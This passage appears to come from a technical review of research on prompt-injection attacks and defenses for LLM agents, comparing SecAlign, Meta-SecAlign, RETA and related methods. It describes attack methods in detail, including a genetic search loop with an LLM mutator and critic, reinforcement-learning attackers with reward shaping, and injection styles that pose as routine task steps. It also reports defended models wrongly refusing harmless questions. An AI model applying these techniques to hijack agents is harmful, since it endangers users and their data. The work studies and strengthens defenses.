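Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, first applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model about nine times the size of those in the earlier tests. With no attack present, the undefended model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's user tasks and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%. SecAlign's training injections had always come at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model gave no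 response.

Meta-SecAlign instead places about half of the training injections at the start of the data. With all else equal, this raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. The final figure is higher than the undefended model's because that model often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck in a loop, and the training happened to fix both faults. Other base models did not show this gain.

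Security also depended on which model wrote the training answers. The fixed attack on AgentDojo succeeded in 7.7% of cases when GPT-5 wrote them, compared with 1.9% when the undefended model wrote them itself. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to style. If the answers don't read like the model's own, part of the training goes into imitating them.

The training set consisted of 19,157 ordinary instruction-following samples, with no tools or agent tasks. The resulting model still resisted fixed attacks in agent environments. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 23.0% to 2.3%, and from 14.7% to 1.9% when the software also repeated the user's request after each tool output (sandwiching). On InjecAgent, where a single tool output contains the injection, it fell from 86.0% to 2.1% without sandwiching. The wording, goals and environments were all new to the model, so these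 results show that the resistance transfers, but only to attacks written without reference to the defense.

Chen and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, GCG with a 20-token suffix and the target word "Hacked". It succeeded in 98.1% of cases on the undefended 70B model, 53.8% on the SecAlign version and 47.1% on Meta-SecAlign. They state that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

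### A genetic search with a language model

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions posted their study in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security 2026. They attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and described all their attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch. The four attack families differ mainly in whether that update changes the tokens of a suffix, the weights of an attacker model, a pool of earlier attempts, or a person's theory of what will work on the agent.

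Nasr and colleagues tested each defense against only some of these attacks. They used gradient-based attacks on only one, a jailbreak defense, and reinforcement learning on four, including StruQ. They tested the other eight, including Meta-SecAlign, in AgentDojo with search and human attackers.

The search is a genetic algorithm in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does the mutating. One round goes as follows:

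1. A controller draws several earlier injections from a database, some of them the best so far and some random.
2. The mutator reads these along with their scores, the attacker's goal and the tool calls that would achieve it, and writes eight new injections.
3. The attack program places each new injection in the environment and runs the agent.
4. A critic, another language model, reads what the agent did, comments on it, and gives the injection a score from 1 to 10.
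5. The new injections enter the database. It sorts them by length and by how much they differ from others, and keeps only the best of each kind, so that one early success does not take over the whole pool.

The critic's score guides the search by distinguishing near misses from hopeless attempts. If the mutator received only the fact that an injection had failed, the search would be little better than guessing.

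Nasr and colleagues ran this on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries per case. They left out the banking tasks, which they considered a less realistic use of today's agents. In the table, the search column shows the share of cases broken within 800 queries, and the median covers only those cases.

| Model and added defense | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
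| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, sandwiching | 79% | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, PIGuard filter | 38% | 0% | 64% | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta-SecAlign's training slowed the attacker down. If each new injection counts as one query, the median success came in the second round of eight against the undefended model and in the fifth against Meta-SecAlign. Three more rounds of automatic rewriting is a small obstacle. PIGuard, a separate model that screens incoming text for injections, helped more, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it.

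GPT-5 Mini resisted the search best among the models without an added defense. OpenAI built protections against prompt injection into the GPT-5 models, but there is no unprotected version to compare, so we can't tell from the 75% how much those protections contributed. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts in parallel would break most of the remaining cases.

### The reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ

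Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ with a language model that had no safety training, and gave the attacker the method section of the StruQ paper. In each of a session's five rounds, the attacker submitted an injection and received StruQ's response and a score. It ran 32 sessions per case, and training shifted its weights toward what had worked in the better sessions. The score measured the probability StruQ assigned to the attacker's target text, so the attacker needed access to StruQ's output probabilities as well as its responses.

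The attack succeeded in every case tested. GCG had already broken StruQ in more than half of cases, so the main new finding is that an attacker can do it with fluent text. The same kind of attacker also broke Circuit Breakers, a training-based jailbreak defense, in 100% of cases.

However, a high score did not always mean a successful attack. When Nasr and colleagues also let the attacker choose the target text, it earned good scores by repeating a string many times, which makes language models in general likely to continue repeating it. These scores therefore revealed little about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues recommend reading the attacks as well as counting them.

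### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge combined one user task and one injection task from AgentDojo. Participants typed the text to insert, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Participants beat every challenge, and they had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success because shorter successful injections earned more points.

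Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the genetic search on 29 scenarios, which covered several models, including Meta-SecAlign, and all the defenses from the AgentDojo tests. The search broke 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries, while the human attackers together broke all of them.

That comparison favors the humans because it matches one run of the search against up to several hundred people working independently. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search did roughly as well as a skilled person, and the humans' 100% mostly reflects how many people took part. The 100% may still be the more relevant number for a deployed agent, since anyone can send it an email.

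Often only a tiny share of submissions succeeded. With sandwiching, GPT-5 Mini followed 0.2% to 0.3% of the injections in its challenge. But these per-submission rates are a poor way to rank defenses. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded behind the PromptGuard filter. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the gap probably comes from differences in who attempted each challenge and what they had already learned.

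### What the successful injections had in common

Nasr and colleagues published successful injections from the search against Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. Most present the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, such as a log entry, a notification to an organizer, or a check required before the agent can display data. Few order the agent to disregard the user. Several imitate company policy or technical documentation and mention details of the record the agent is reading. In the attacks on StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker mostly imitated system-level instructions.

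The search also included encodings, foreign languages, poems and various file formats. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy new to the research literature. The attacker's advantage came from fitting known tricks to each case.

This may explain why Meta-SecAlign's training helped so little. Its training injections, like StruQ's, came from unrelated samples. A question about the history of yoga is easy to recognize as foreign when it appears next to the name of a dish, but a request to notify the organizer of the event the user asked about is harder to recognize. Most of the TAP injections against StruQ were also related to the user's request. But the published examples did not come from attacks on Meta-SecAlign, so for that model the explanation is only plausible.

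### Training an attacker in advance

The genetic search starts from scratch on each case and needs feedback throughout. RL-Hammer and PISmith instead train an attacker model once, and that model then writes injections for new cases without further feedback.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. It trains an attacker, the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to rewrite plain malicious instructions. According to *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reuses the RL-Hammer code, the data are 510 InjecAgent cases combining 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions. The cases are randomly split into 310 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives the released settings as 20 passes, with 32 injections per case in each pass, so 310 training cases would require about 198,000 injections.

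Both attackers learn through an algorithm called GRPO. For each training case, the attacker writes a group of K injections, and each receives a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one:

`advantage of injection i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group`

Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every injection in a group fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. If each injection has an independent 1% chance of success, about 85% of groups of 16 will fail completely. A good defense can therefore stop the attacker from learning even if it is far from unbreakable.

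RL-Hammer deals with this by adding a second target that is easier to attack. An injection that fools only the easy target still earns a partial reward, which gives the attacker something to improve on. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found this insufficient against strong defenses and changed the learning rule instead. With ordinary GRPO, the attacker tended to produce near copies of its first few successes and stop exploring too early. PISmith adds a reward for variety whenever the attacker's output becomes too uniform. It also multiplies the advantage of successful injections, by up to about five when successes are rare, and reduces the multiplier as they become common. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses a learned feedback signal that gives the attacker more information than success or failure alone.

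Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on 100 question-answering samples from a single dataset, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target. PISmith could only send inputs to the target and see its outputs. They tested it on 13 benchmarks of question answering, document retrieval and long texts, 12 of which it had not trained on. For InjecAgent, they trained on RL-Hammer's split. They also retrained RL-Hammer with the same starting model and data as PISmith. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded. TAP, PAIR and Strategy are search methods that optimize an injection separately for each test case.

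| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B | Average over 13 benchmarks | InjecAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best hand-written template | 7% | 1% |
| TAP | 11% | 3% |
| PAIR | 16% | 1% |
| Strategy | 21% | 4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% | 6% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 98% |
| PISmith | 87% | 99% |

With ten attempts per case, PISmith's average success rate over the 13 benchmarks rose to 100%. Removing either of its changes to GRPO lowered the single-attempt average, to 9% without the reward for variety and 57% without the multiplier.

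RL-Hammer's average success rate rose only from 48% with one attempt to 70% with ten. If all cases were equally hard and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have succeeded in 99.9% of cases. RL-Hammer had apparently learned a way of writing that works well on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others. On long documents where the user demanded only the answer, it succeeded in 1% of attempts, while PISmith succeeded in 61%.

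The two columns show different kinds of transfer. PISmith handled the new user requests and documents in the 13 benchmarks well after training on only 100 samples. There is less evidence of transfer to new attacker goals, because the goals, such as inserting a phishing link or promotional content, came from the same evaluation platform throughout. InjecAgent provides almost no evidence of transfer to new goals. Its split is random over combinations, so each of the 30 attacker instructions appears in about ten training cases on average, and a test case usually pairs an instruction and a user task that both appeared in training.

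The weak results for TAP and PAIR also show that attacks from the same family can differ greatly in strength. Both are search methods, like Nasr and colleagues' genetic search, but they succeeded in far fewer cases than the 96% it reached on the 70B version. The tasks and target models differed, but so did the mutator, scoring and budget. An evaluation that reported only TAP and PAIR would have made Meta-SecAlign look fairly safe.

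Yin and colleagues used OpenAI's smaller models for their AgentDojo tests because Meta-SecAlign-8B completes too few of the tasks. None of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded more than 2% of the time against GPT-5-nano. After training on the workspace environment, PISmith succeeded against the same model in 24% of single attempts. The rate rose to 52% when they added training cases from a second agent benchmark.

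### Does training on fixed attacks fail to generalize?

Strong evidence supports Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that training against a fixed set of attacks fails quickly under adaptive attack, but their claim that such training does not generalize is too broad. Meta-SecAlign's training carried over from recipes and trivia to email tools and web pages, and it cut the success rate of an unfamiliar attack template by a factor of ten. It would give some protection to a developer who is mainly worried about injections copied from the internet.

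The drop in protection from the fixed attack to the search also reflects several changes at once. The fixed attack gets one attempt, while the search gets up to 800 and uses feedback from each. The number of attempts alone could in principle explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues reported a 1.9% success rate for the fixed attack with sandwiching. If each attempt independently succeeded at that rate, the attack would succeed in half of all cases by the 37th attempt, which is close to the median Nasr and colleagues measured. The match is partly a coincidence, because the search's early attempts were weaker than the fixed message. On the undefended model, the fixed message worked on the first attempt 35% of the time, yet the search took a median of 14 queries. Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of more attempts would require a test with 800 varied injections chosen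 without using the agent's responses, and Nasr and colleagues' comparison has no such control.

Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually can't watch the agent think, rerun the user's request hundreds of times, or have a critic grade each failure. These limits give Meta-SecAlign little protection, since anyone can download the model and practice attacks in private. PISmith's attacker also needed no feedback once it was trained. It succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt per case, on mostly unfamiliar benchmarks. It still had to see the user's instruction and the surrounding document when writing the injection, and an outsider would often have to guess both.

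Case selection has probably pushed the attack success rates up somewhat. The 80 cases in the search test are under a tenth of AgentDojo, and they seem easier to attack than the rest. The fixed message succeeded in 35% of them on the undefended Llama model, compared with 23% in Chen and colleagues' run on the full benchmark. On Meta-SecAlign, it succeeded in 5%, compared with 2.3% in the full run. Case selection can't explain a rate of 96%, but the exact figure may not hold for the other cases. The 69% and 100% from the human comparison deserve more caution, because they come from only 29 scenarios with a mixture of models and defenses.

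*AutoDojo* compared RL-Hammer and PISmith on a GPT-4o-mini agent, first with an equal and limited training budget and then with the longer training schedules their creators had published. With longer training, both attackers improved against nearly every defense, PISmith by a wide margin. A defense may therefore survive a short run only because the attacker was undertrained.

Nasr and colleagues recommend optimizing attacks inside the training loop, and the largest gap is that their evidence for this remedy comes from image classifiers. None of the 12 defenses they tested was a language model trained to ignore injections optimized against it. The closest was Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective to recognize adaptive injections, and the reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it in every case. Attacks also broke prompt-based defenses and filters, including some that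 don't train the protected model. The experiments therefore show that training on fixed attacks is insufficient, but they can't show that the fixed attacks were the reason. Testing that would require running the same search against two versions of the same model, one trained on fixed injections and one on optimized ones. Chen, Peng and colleagues later ran such a comparison for SecPO, and other groups have trained models on injections collected with RL-Hammer and PISmith.

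## Whether trained models learn surface cues or the user's task

Meta-SecAlign's training carried over to new tools and tasks, but lost most of its effect once attackers could revise their injections. This may be because the model didn't learn the rule its developers intended, which was to take instructions from the user and treat everything else as information. A model that ignores text resembling the training injections gives the same answers on the training examples, so training doesn't favor the intended rule. Researchers call such a substitute rule a shortcut.

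When Chen and colleagues first tried SecAlign on agents, they noticed that the model had learned an obvious shortcut, which was to ignore whichever instruction came last. Other shortcuts may be less obvious. To find them, researchers change a single cue while keeping the correct answer the same, or change the correct answer while keeping the cue.

### Moving a sentence between roles

Standard tests always put the attack in the untrusted part of the input, so they can't show whether a model's response depends on where an instruction comes from. To test this, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on data modeled on the instruction hierarchy. In each of their 50 test cases, the system prompt set a limit, such as that a finance assistant must not recommend specific investments, and the user asked for what the limit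 ruled out. They then added the same sentence, telling the model to drop its limits, to either the untrusted user message or the trusted system prompt.

A model that respects roles should refuse when the user writes this sentence and be more willing to comply when the developer does. The original model refused 100% of the time when the user wrote it and 74% when the developer did. After fine-tuning, those rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. A system prompt that sets a limit and then cancels it contradicts itself, so it isn't obvious that the model should comply. Still, fine-tuning made the model refuse almost as often for the developer as for the user, which suggests that it had learned to react to the sentence wherever it appeared.

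Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples with no attacks in them, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorizing attack phrases. Each system prompt gave a task, and each user message could pass for either data or a request. For example, the task might be to label a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the message might ask what would happen if humans lived forever. The right response is the label "Hypothetical". To test the model, they told it to check a password and attacked it with prompts from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust. The table shows the share of attacks it handled correctly.

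| Attack set | Original model | After training | After training with swapped examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, prompt extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The last column came from investigating the failures. In one, the model obeyed a user's request to check a sentence's grammar, a task similar to those in its training system prompts. Wang and colleagues swapped the system and user text in their validation examples and found that the model's answers hardly changed, because it had been identifying the instruction by the type of task. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with answers that still followed the system prompt, removed much of the problem.

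The retrained model had another shortcut. It apparently treated the first few tokens as privileged and everything after them as roughly equal. When Wang and colleagues put a few general sentences, such as a reminder to be truthful, before the password instruction, accuracy on one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences lowered accuracy much less when placed after the instruction. To check whether distance from the start mattered apart from the sentences' meaning, they inserted blank filler in one test and changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, in another. Accuracy fell in both tests as the instruction moved away from the start.

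Wang and colleagues argue that patching shortcuts one at a time never ends, and propose making the real boundary between the system prompt and the user's message easier to detect. Their method leaves a gap of 256 or 512 in the position IDs between the two. On the first training set, this raised resistance to prompt extraction from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma, another open-weight model. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by at most two points on Llama. But resistance to hijacking on Llama rose only from 33% to 37%, while the swapped examples, a patch they regard as a stopgap, had raised it to 72%. Adding the gap to the swapped training data improved the results further.

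### Harmless text that looks like an attack

These experiments involve direct attacks and models that Wang and colleagues trained themselves. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless inputs to look for shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign. In one test, they put two unrelated exam questions from the MMLU benchmark in a single prompt and scored the answers separately.

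| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The defended models answered the first question almost as usual and often refused the second. This fits their training, in which the injection was an extra task at the end of the input. Refusing the second question is a mistake only if both questions are in the user's part of the prompt, since StruQ and SecAlign are supposed to ignore a second task in the data.

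The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues tested models on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. On Llama 3, refusals rose from 7.1% to 12.4% with StruQ and to 15.9% with SecAlign. On Mistral, they rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign. The largest change amounts to 14 prompts. They write that a trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points in both fine-tuned models and separate filters, but only two filters in their results show an effect that large. Trigger words explain only part of the refusals even in those two filters. Deleting the words cut refusals from 53.9% to 23.8% in one and from 58.5% to 47.7% in the other.

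*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains why a shortcut should also let attacks through. If trigger words, a late position or a security-related topic are enough to separate attacks from normal text in the training data, training does little to make the model learn anything harder, and the model treats an attack without those cues as harmless. For position, however, the loss of security seems small. In SecAlign's own tests, moving an injection to the start of the data raised its success rate by less than five points. SecAlign must have learned something besides position, even though its reaction to position can ruin a legitimate answer. An attacker who wants a large gain has to find cues that nobody has listed, as an adaptive search does.

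### The gap between static and adaptive attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a search raises attack success against seven defenses, including Meta-SecAlign, two prompting methods and several detectors. For each defense, it compares the most successful of five fixed AgentDojo attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the success rates of these strongest attacks averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher than the fixed one.

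Results varied widely around the average, and the defenses that looked best on fixed attacks worsened the most. The PIGuard filter went from 5.7% to 50.0% on Qwen3-4B and Meta-SecAlign from 4.5% to 25.0%, while sandwiching rose only from 25.5% to 27.5%.

Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of test cases. The static figures cover 420 cases, while the adaptive figures cover 40 that He and colleagues selected because a simple template had already worked on the undefended model. The undefended model also shows a gap, from 46.2% to 57.5%, although it has no defense to get around. About half of the 20-point average rise could therefore be unrelated to the defenses.

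He and colleagues argue that all seven defenses respond to properties of the untrusted text, or to the behavior it triggers, and never check whether the agent's next action serves the user. An attacker can change the text freely while keeping the same goal. Against training-based defenses, for example, their search found an injection written as a friendly account of work already done, with the malicious link included as a helpful resource and no command. Such examples show that rewording can work, but they don't prove that it works because the task check is missing. Testing that would require comparing models trained with and without such a check.

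### Training a model to check its actions against the request

He and colleagues built their defense, RETA, around the user's request because it is the one part of the input that the attacker can't rewrite. Before each tool call, the model writes a short rationale that should point out anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect the agent, and should derive the planned tool calls from the user's request alone.

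Training has two stages. In the first, an attacker model learns by reinforcement learning to write injections that hijack an undefended copy of the target. It starts from six weak templates and earns a reward for each success. Like PISmith's attacker, it also earns a reward for variety, which RETA calculates as follows:

1. A language model describes the strategy behind each new injection in a sentence or two.
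2. The program compares that description with a dictionary of 32 basic strategies, learned from earlier injections, and picks out the few that together come closest to it.
3. A judge model gives a score s from 1 to 5 for how well those strategies explain the new injection.
4. The attacker receives a variety reward of 1 − (s − 1)/4, so an injection that the dictionary already explains fully earns nothing.

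Every 50 steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary to include successful injections that it had explained poorly. All successful injections go into the training set for the second stage.

In the second stage, the undefended model first rewrites recordings of hijacked runs into safe runs with the required reasoning. The defended model learns from these and then practices on the collected attacks. It receives two larger rewards, for not carrying out the injected task and for completing the user's task, and a smaller one for its reasoning. A judge scores the reasoning at each step, giving half a point for each condition, and the smaller reward is the average over all steps.

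The first-stage attacker never attacks the model being defended. In terms of the min-max objective, the second stage again minimizes loss over a fixed set of attacks, but this set is much larger and more varied than a few hand-written templates.

### Attacks that RETA did not train on

He and colleagues trained RETA on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested it on AgentDojo's original four environments. None of the five fixed templates in the test appeared in training, but one, an order to ignore earlier instructions, closely resembles one of the six starting templates. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen3-4B, followed by the share of user tasks completed.

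| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | RETA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five unseen templates, average | 33.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| TAP | 25.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Strategy | 32.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Genetic search | 57.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| AutoInject | 35.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| RL-Hammer | 17.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| PISmith | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| User tasks completed, adaptive attacks | 57.5% | 69.2% | 55.8% |
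| User tasks completed, no attack | 61.9% | 64.9% | 60.8% |

RETA never trained on the family of attacks that includes TAP, Strategy and the genetic search. The other three adaptive attacks use reinforcement learning, as RETA's own attacker does. RETA did better than Meta-SecAlign against both groups. The difference was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 3.8% of the time against RETA and 5.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

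These figures don't show that RETA would survive the attacks that broke Meta-SecAlign elsewhere, because He and colleagues' attacks were much weaker. A simple template had already worked on the undefended model in the 40 selected cases, yet RL-Hammer hijacked that model in only seven of them and the genetic search in 23. An attack that often fails against an undefended model is a poor test of a defended one. RL-Hammer and PISmith were limited to 80 queries per case, and the genetic search to 200, compared with 800 for Nasr and colleagues' search. Nasr and colleagues' search broke the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases, while He and colleagues' genetic search broke the Qwen3-4B version in 25%, though the models and cases also differed.

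Comparisons between versions of RETA are more informative because all of them faced the same search. The three trained versions in this table used reinforcement learning.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Unseen templates | Genetic search | User tasks completed, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| First-stage attacks, without task reasoning | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
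| Full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Most of the improvement came from better training attacks, which cut the number of cases broken by the genetic search from 20 to 7. The last step cut it to 3, but that step both added the task reasoning and changed how the rewards were combined. A separate experiment with supervised fine-tuning isolated the effect of the reasoning better. Adding it lowered the success rate of unseen templates from 19.6% to 4.2% and the number of cases broken by the search from 16 to 11. Reasoning about the user's task therefore clearly helps against fixed attacks. It also helped against the search, but that evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the choice of training attacks seems to matter more.

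He and colleagues credit the variety reward with much of this, but their direct test is inconclusive. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it on an unseen template. By the last phase, the template succeeded in 20% of cases with the variety reward and 25% without it.

### Training on internal activations

RETA depends on what the model writes before it acts. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, leave the reasoning alone and train the model's internal state instead. Their method uses pairs of inputs that are identical except that one contains an injection. Both inputs end with the same few formatting tokens, usually about six, which mark the start of the model's reply. By then the model has processed everything before them. Training makes its activations (the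 vectors it computes at each layer) at those tokens match the ones that the original model produces on the clean input:

`loss = sum over layers l and tokens t of ‖ h_θ(attacked input)[l, t] − h_0(clean input)[l, t] ‖²`

Here h_θ denotes the activations of the model in training and h_0 those of the original model. If the activations matched perfectly at every layer, the model would begin its reply as if the injection were absent. A second version of the defense trains on outputs, teaching the model to respond to the attacked input with the original model's answer to the clean input, including all of its reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens.

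Both versions used the same 500 pairs, with injections as simple as SecAlign's, plus 500 harmless examples to preserve utility. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker from scratch against each defended model, with about 19,200 attempts. For each of 108 new AlpacaFarm examples, the attacker wrote eight suffixes meant to make the reply begin with "Hacked". The static columns show the average success rate of four fixed attacks with the same goal, and the adaptive columns show the share of examples in which at least one of the eight suffixes worked (ASR@8).

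| Model | Static: undefended | Static: activation-trained | Static: output-trained | Adaptive: undefended | Adaptive: activation-trained | Adaptive: output-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
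| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

Three of the models resisted fixed attacks almost perfectly, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them at rates between 59% and 98%. For activation training on Qwen3-8B, the number of attempts explains little of this difference. If eight independent attempts each succeeded at the static rate of 0.7%, at least one would succeed in about 5% of examples, far below the observed 59.3%. On Gemma the defense failed almost completely (Shah and colleagues also report 100% for both trained versions). Training the model to process attacked and clean inputs alike therefore worked well against the kinds of injection in the training pairs but only partly against others.

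Activation training still did better than output training against the adaptive attacker on four of the five models, with the largest difference on Qwen3-8B. The GPT-OSS-20B result is harder to interpret. The attacker's best of eight suffixes succeeded against the activation-trained model 37.0% of the time, which is less often than a single hand-written template did on average, so 37.0% probably understates how vulnerable the model is to adaptive attacks.

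Shah and colleagues also tested how much each version depends on its reasoning, though only for jailbreaks. They replaced the defended model's reasoning with text from the undefended model that argued for complying with a harmful request. The activation-trained versions of all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, while the output-trained versions of most of them complied. This could matter for a defense like RETA, which an attacker might try to defeat by influencing the model's reasoning. But refusing is enough to stop a jailbreak, whereas an agent facing an injection also has to finish the user's task.

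### Injections that pose as part of the task

In principle, checking an instruction against the user's request works however the instruction is worded. An agent asked to summarize the morning's mail has no reason to obey an email that tells it to forward invoices to a stranger. The check is much less decisive when the task depends on the data. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file includes a note that the supplier has changed banks. The user wants the bill paid, and the account number has to come from the file, so the agent can't tell from the request alone whether the note is a genuine correction or an attack.

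RETA's second condition, that tool calls should follow from the user's request alone, doesn't settle such cases. A model that applies it strictly can't pay the bill, but if the model accepts details from the file, an attacker can supply them. Most of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues published used a milder form of this ambiguity, presenting the attacker's action as a routine step. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that similar social-engineering attacks could still get past SecPO.

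He and colleagues did train on some attacks of this type. One strategy in their dictionary rewrites the attacker's goal as an item on the task's to-do list. But they break down their results by attack method and don't report how often injections that pose as part of the task succeed compared with unrelated ones. Shah and colleagues' adaptive test doesn't provide this comparison either, because printing "Hacked" is never a plausible step in the user's task and their tests involve no tools. A direct test would pair each user task with two injections that have the same goal, one presented as a separate order and the other as a necessary step.

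The closest available evidence is He and colleagues' review of RETA's failures, which describes two patterns but gives no counts. In some successful attacks, the model wrote that the injected request was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. The security reward depends only on the outcome of the whole run, so training doesn't directly penalize a step whose action contradicts its reasoning. In other runs, the model resisted the attack but failed the user's task because it also rejected information the task required. It sometimes rejected required information even when the data was clean.

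The second pattern may explain part of RETA's loss of utility. On Qwen3-4B under adaptive attack, RETA completed 55.8% of user tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign. Without an attack, its overall rate stayed within about a point of the undefended model's, but its rate on travel tasks fell from 65% to 45%. Writing out the reasoning also increased the average run on Slack tasks from 3.5 to 9.4 seconds and token use by about 74%.

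Activation training adds no reasoning at run time, but it reduced utility. On GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on clean language tasks fell from 88.8% to 72.1% with activation training and to 86.0% with output training. On Phi-4-reasoning, it fell from 69.6% to 66.8% with activation training and to 6.7% with output training. Output training's lower attack success rate on Phi-4-reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness, because a model that rarely does what the user asks may not do what the attacker asks either.

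## PIPETTE and ToolHazard: how varied the training attacks are

In the RETA experiments, most of the gain in robustness came from replacing a few fixed templates with injections from a trained attacker model. That model supplied more injections and more kinds of injection, so the gain could have come from either. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects before building a new defense similar to RETA.

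### A bigger collection of attacks

He and colleagues ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. Against the undefended Qwen3-4B, PISmith found a working injection for 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer for 33.39%. The researchers kept every injection that worked at any stage, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer, and retrained the undefended model on each collection. They then did the same with Llama-3.1-8B.

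The test used 40 AgentDojo cases and three attacks that neither collection contained. One was ChatInject, a fixed template that imitates the formatting of a chat. The other two were searches, TAP and the genetic search from Nasr et al., with about 250 attempts per case. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful of the three broke. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

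| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

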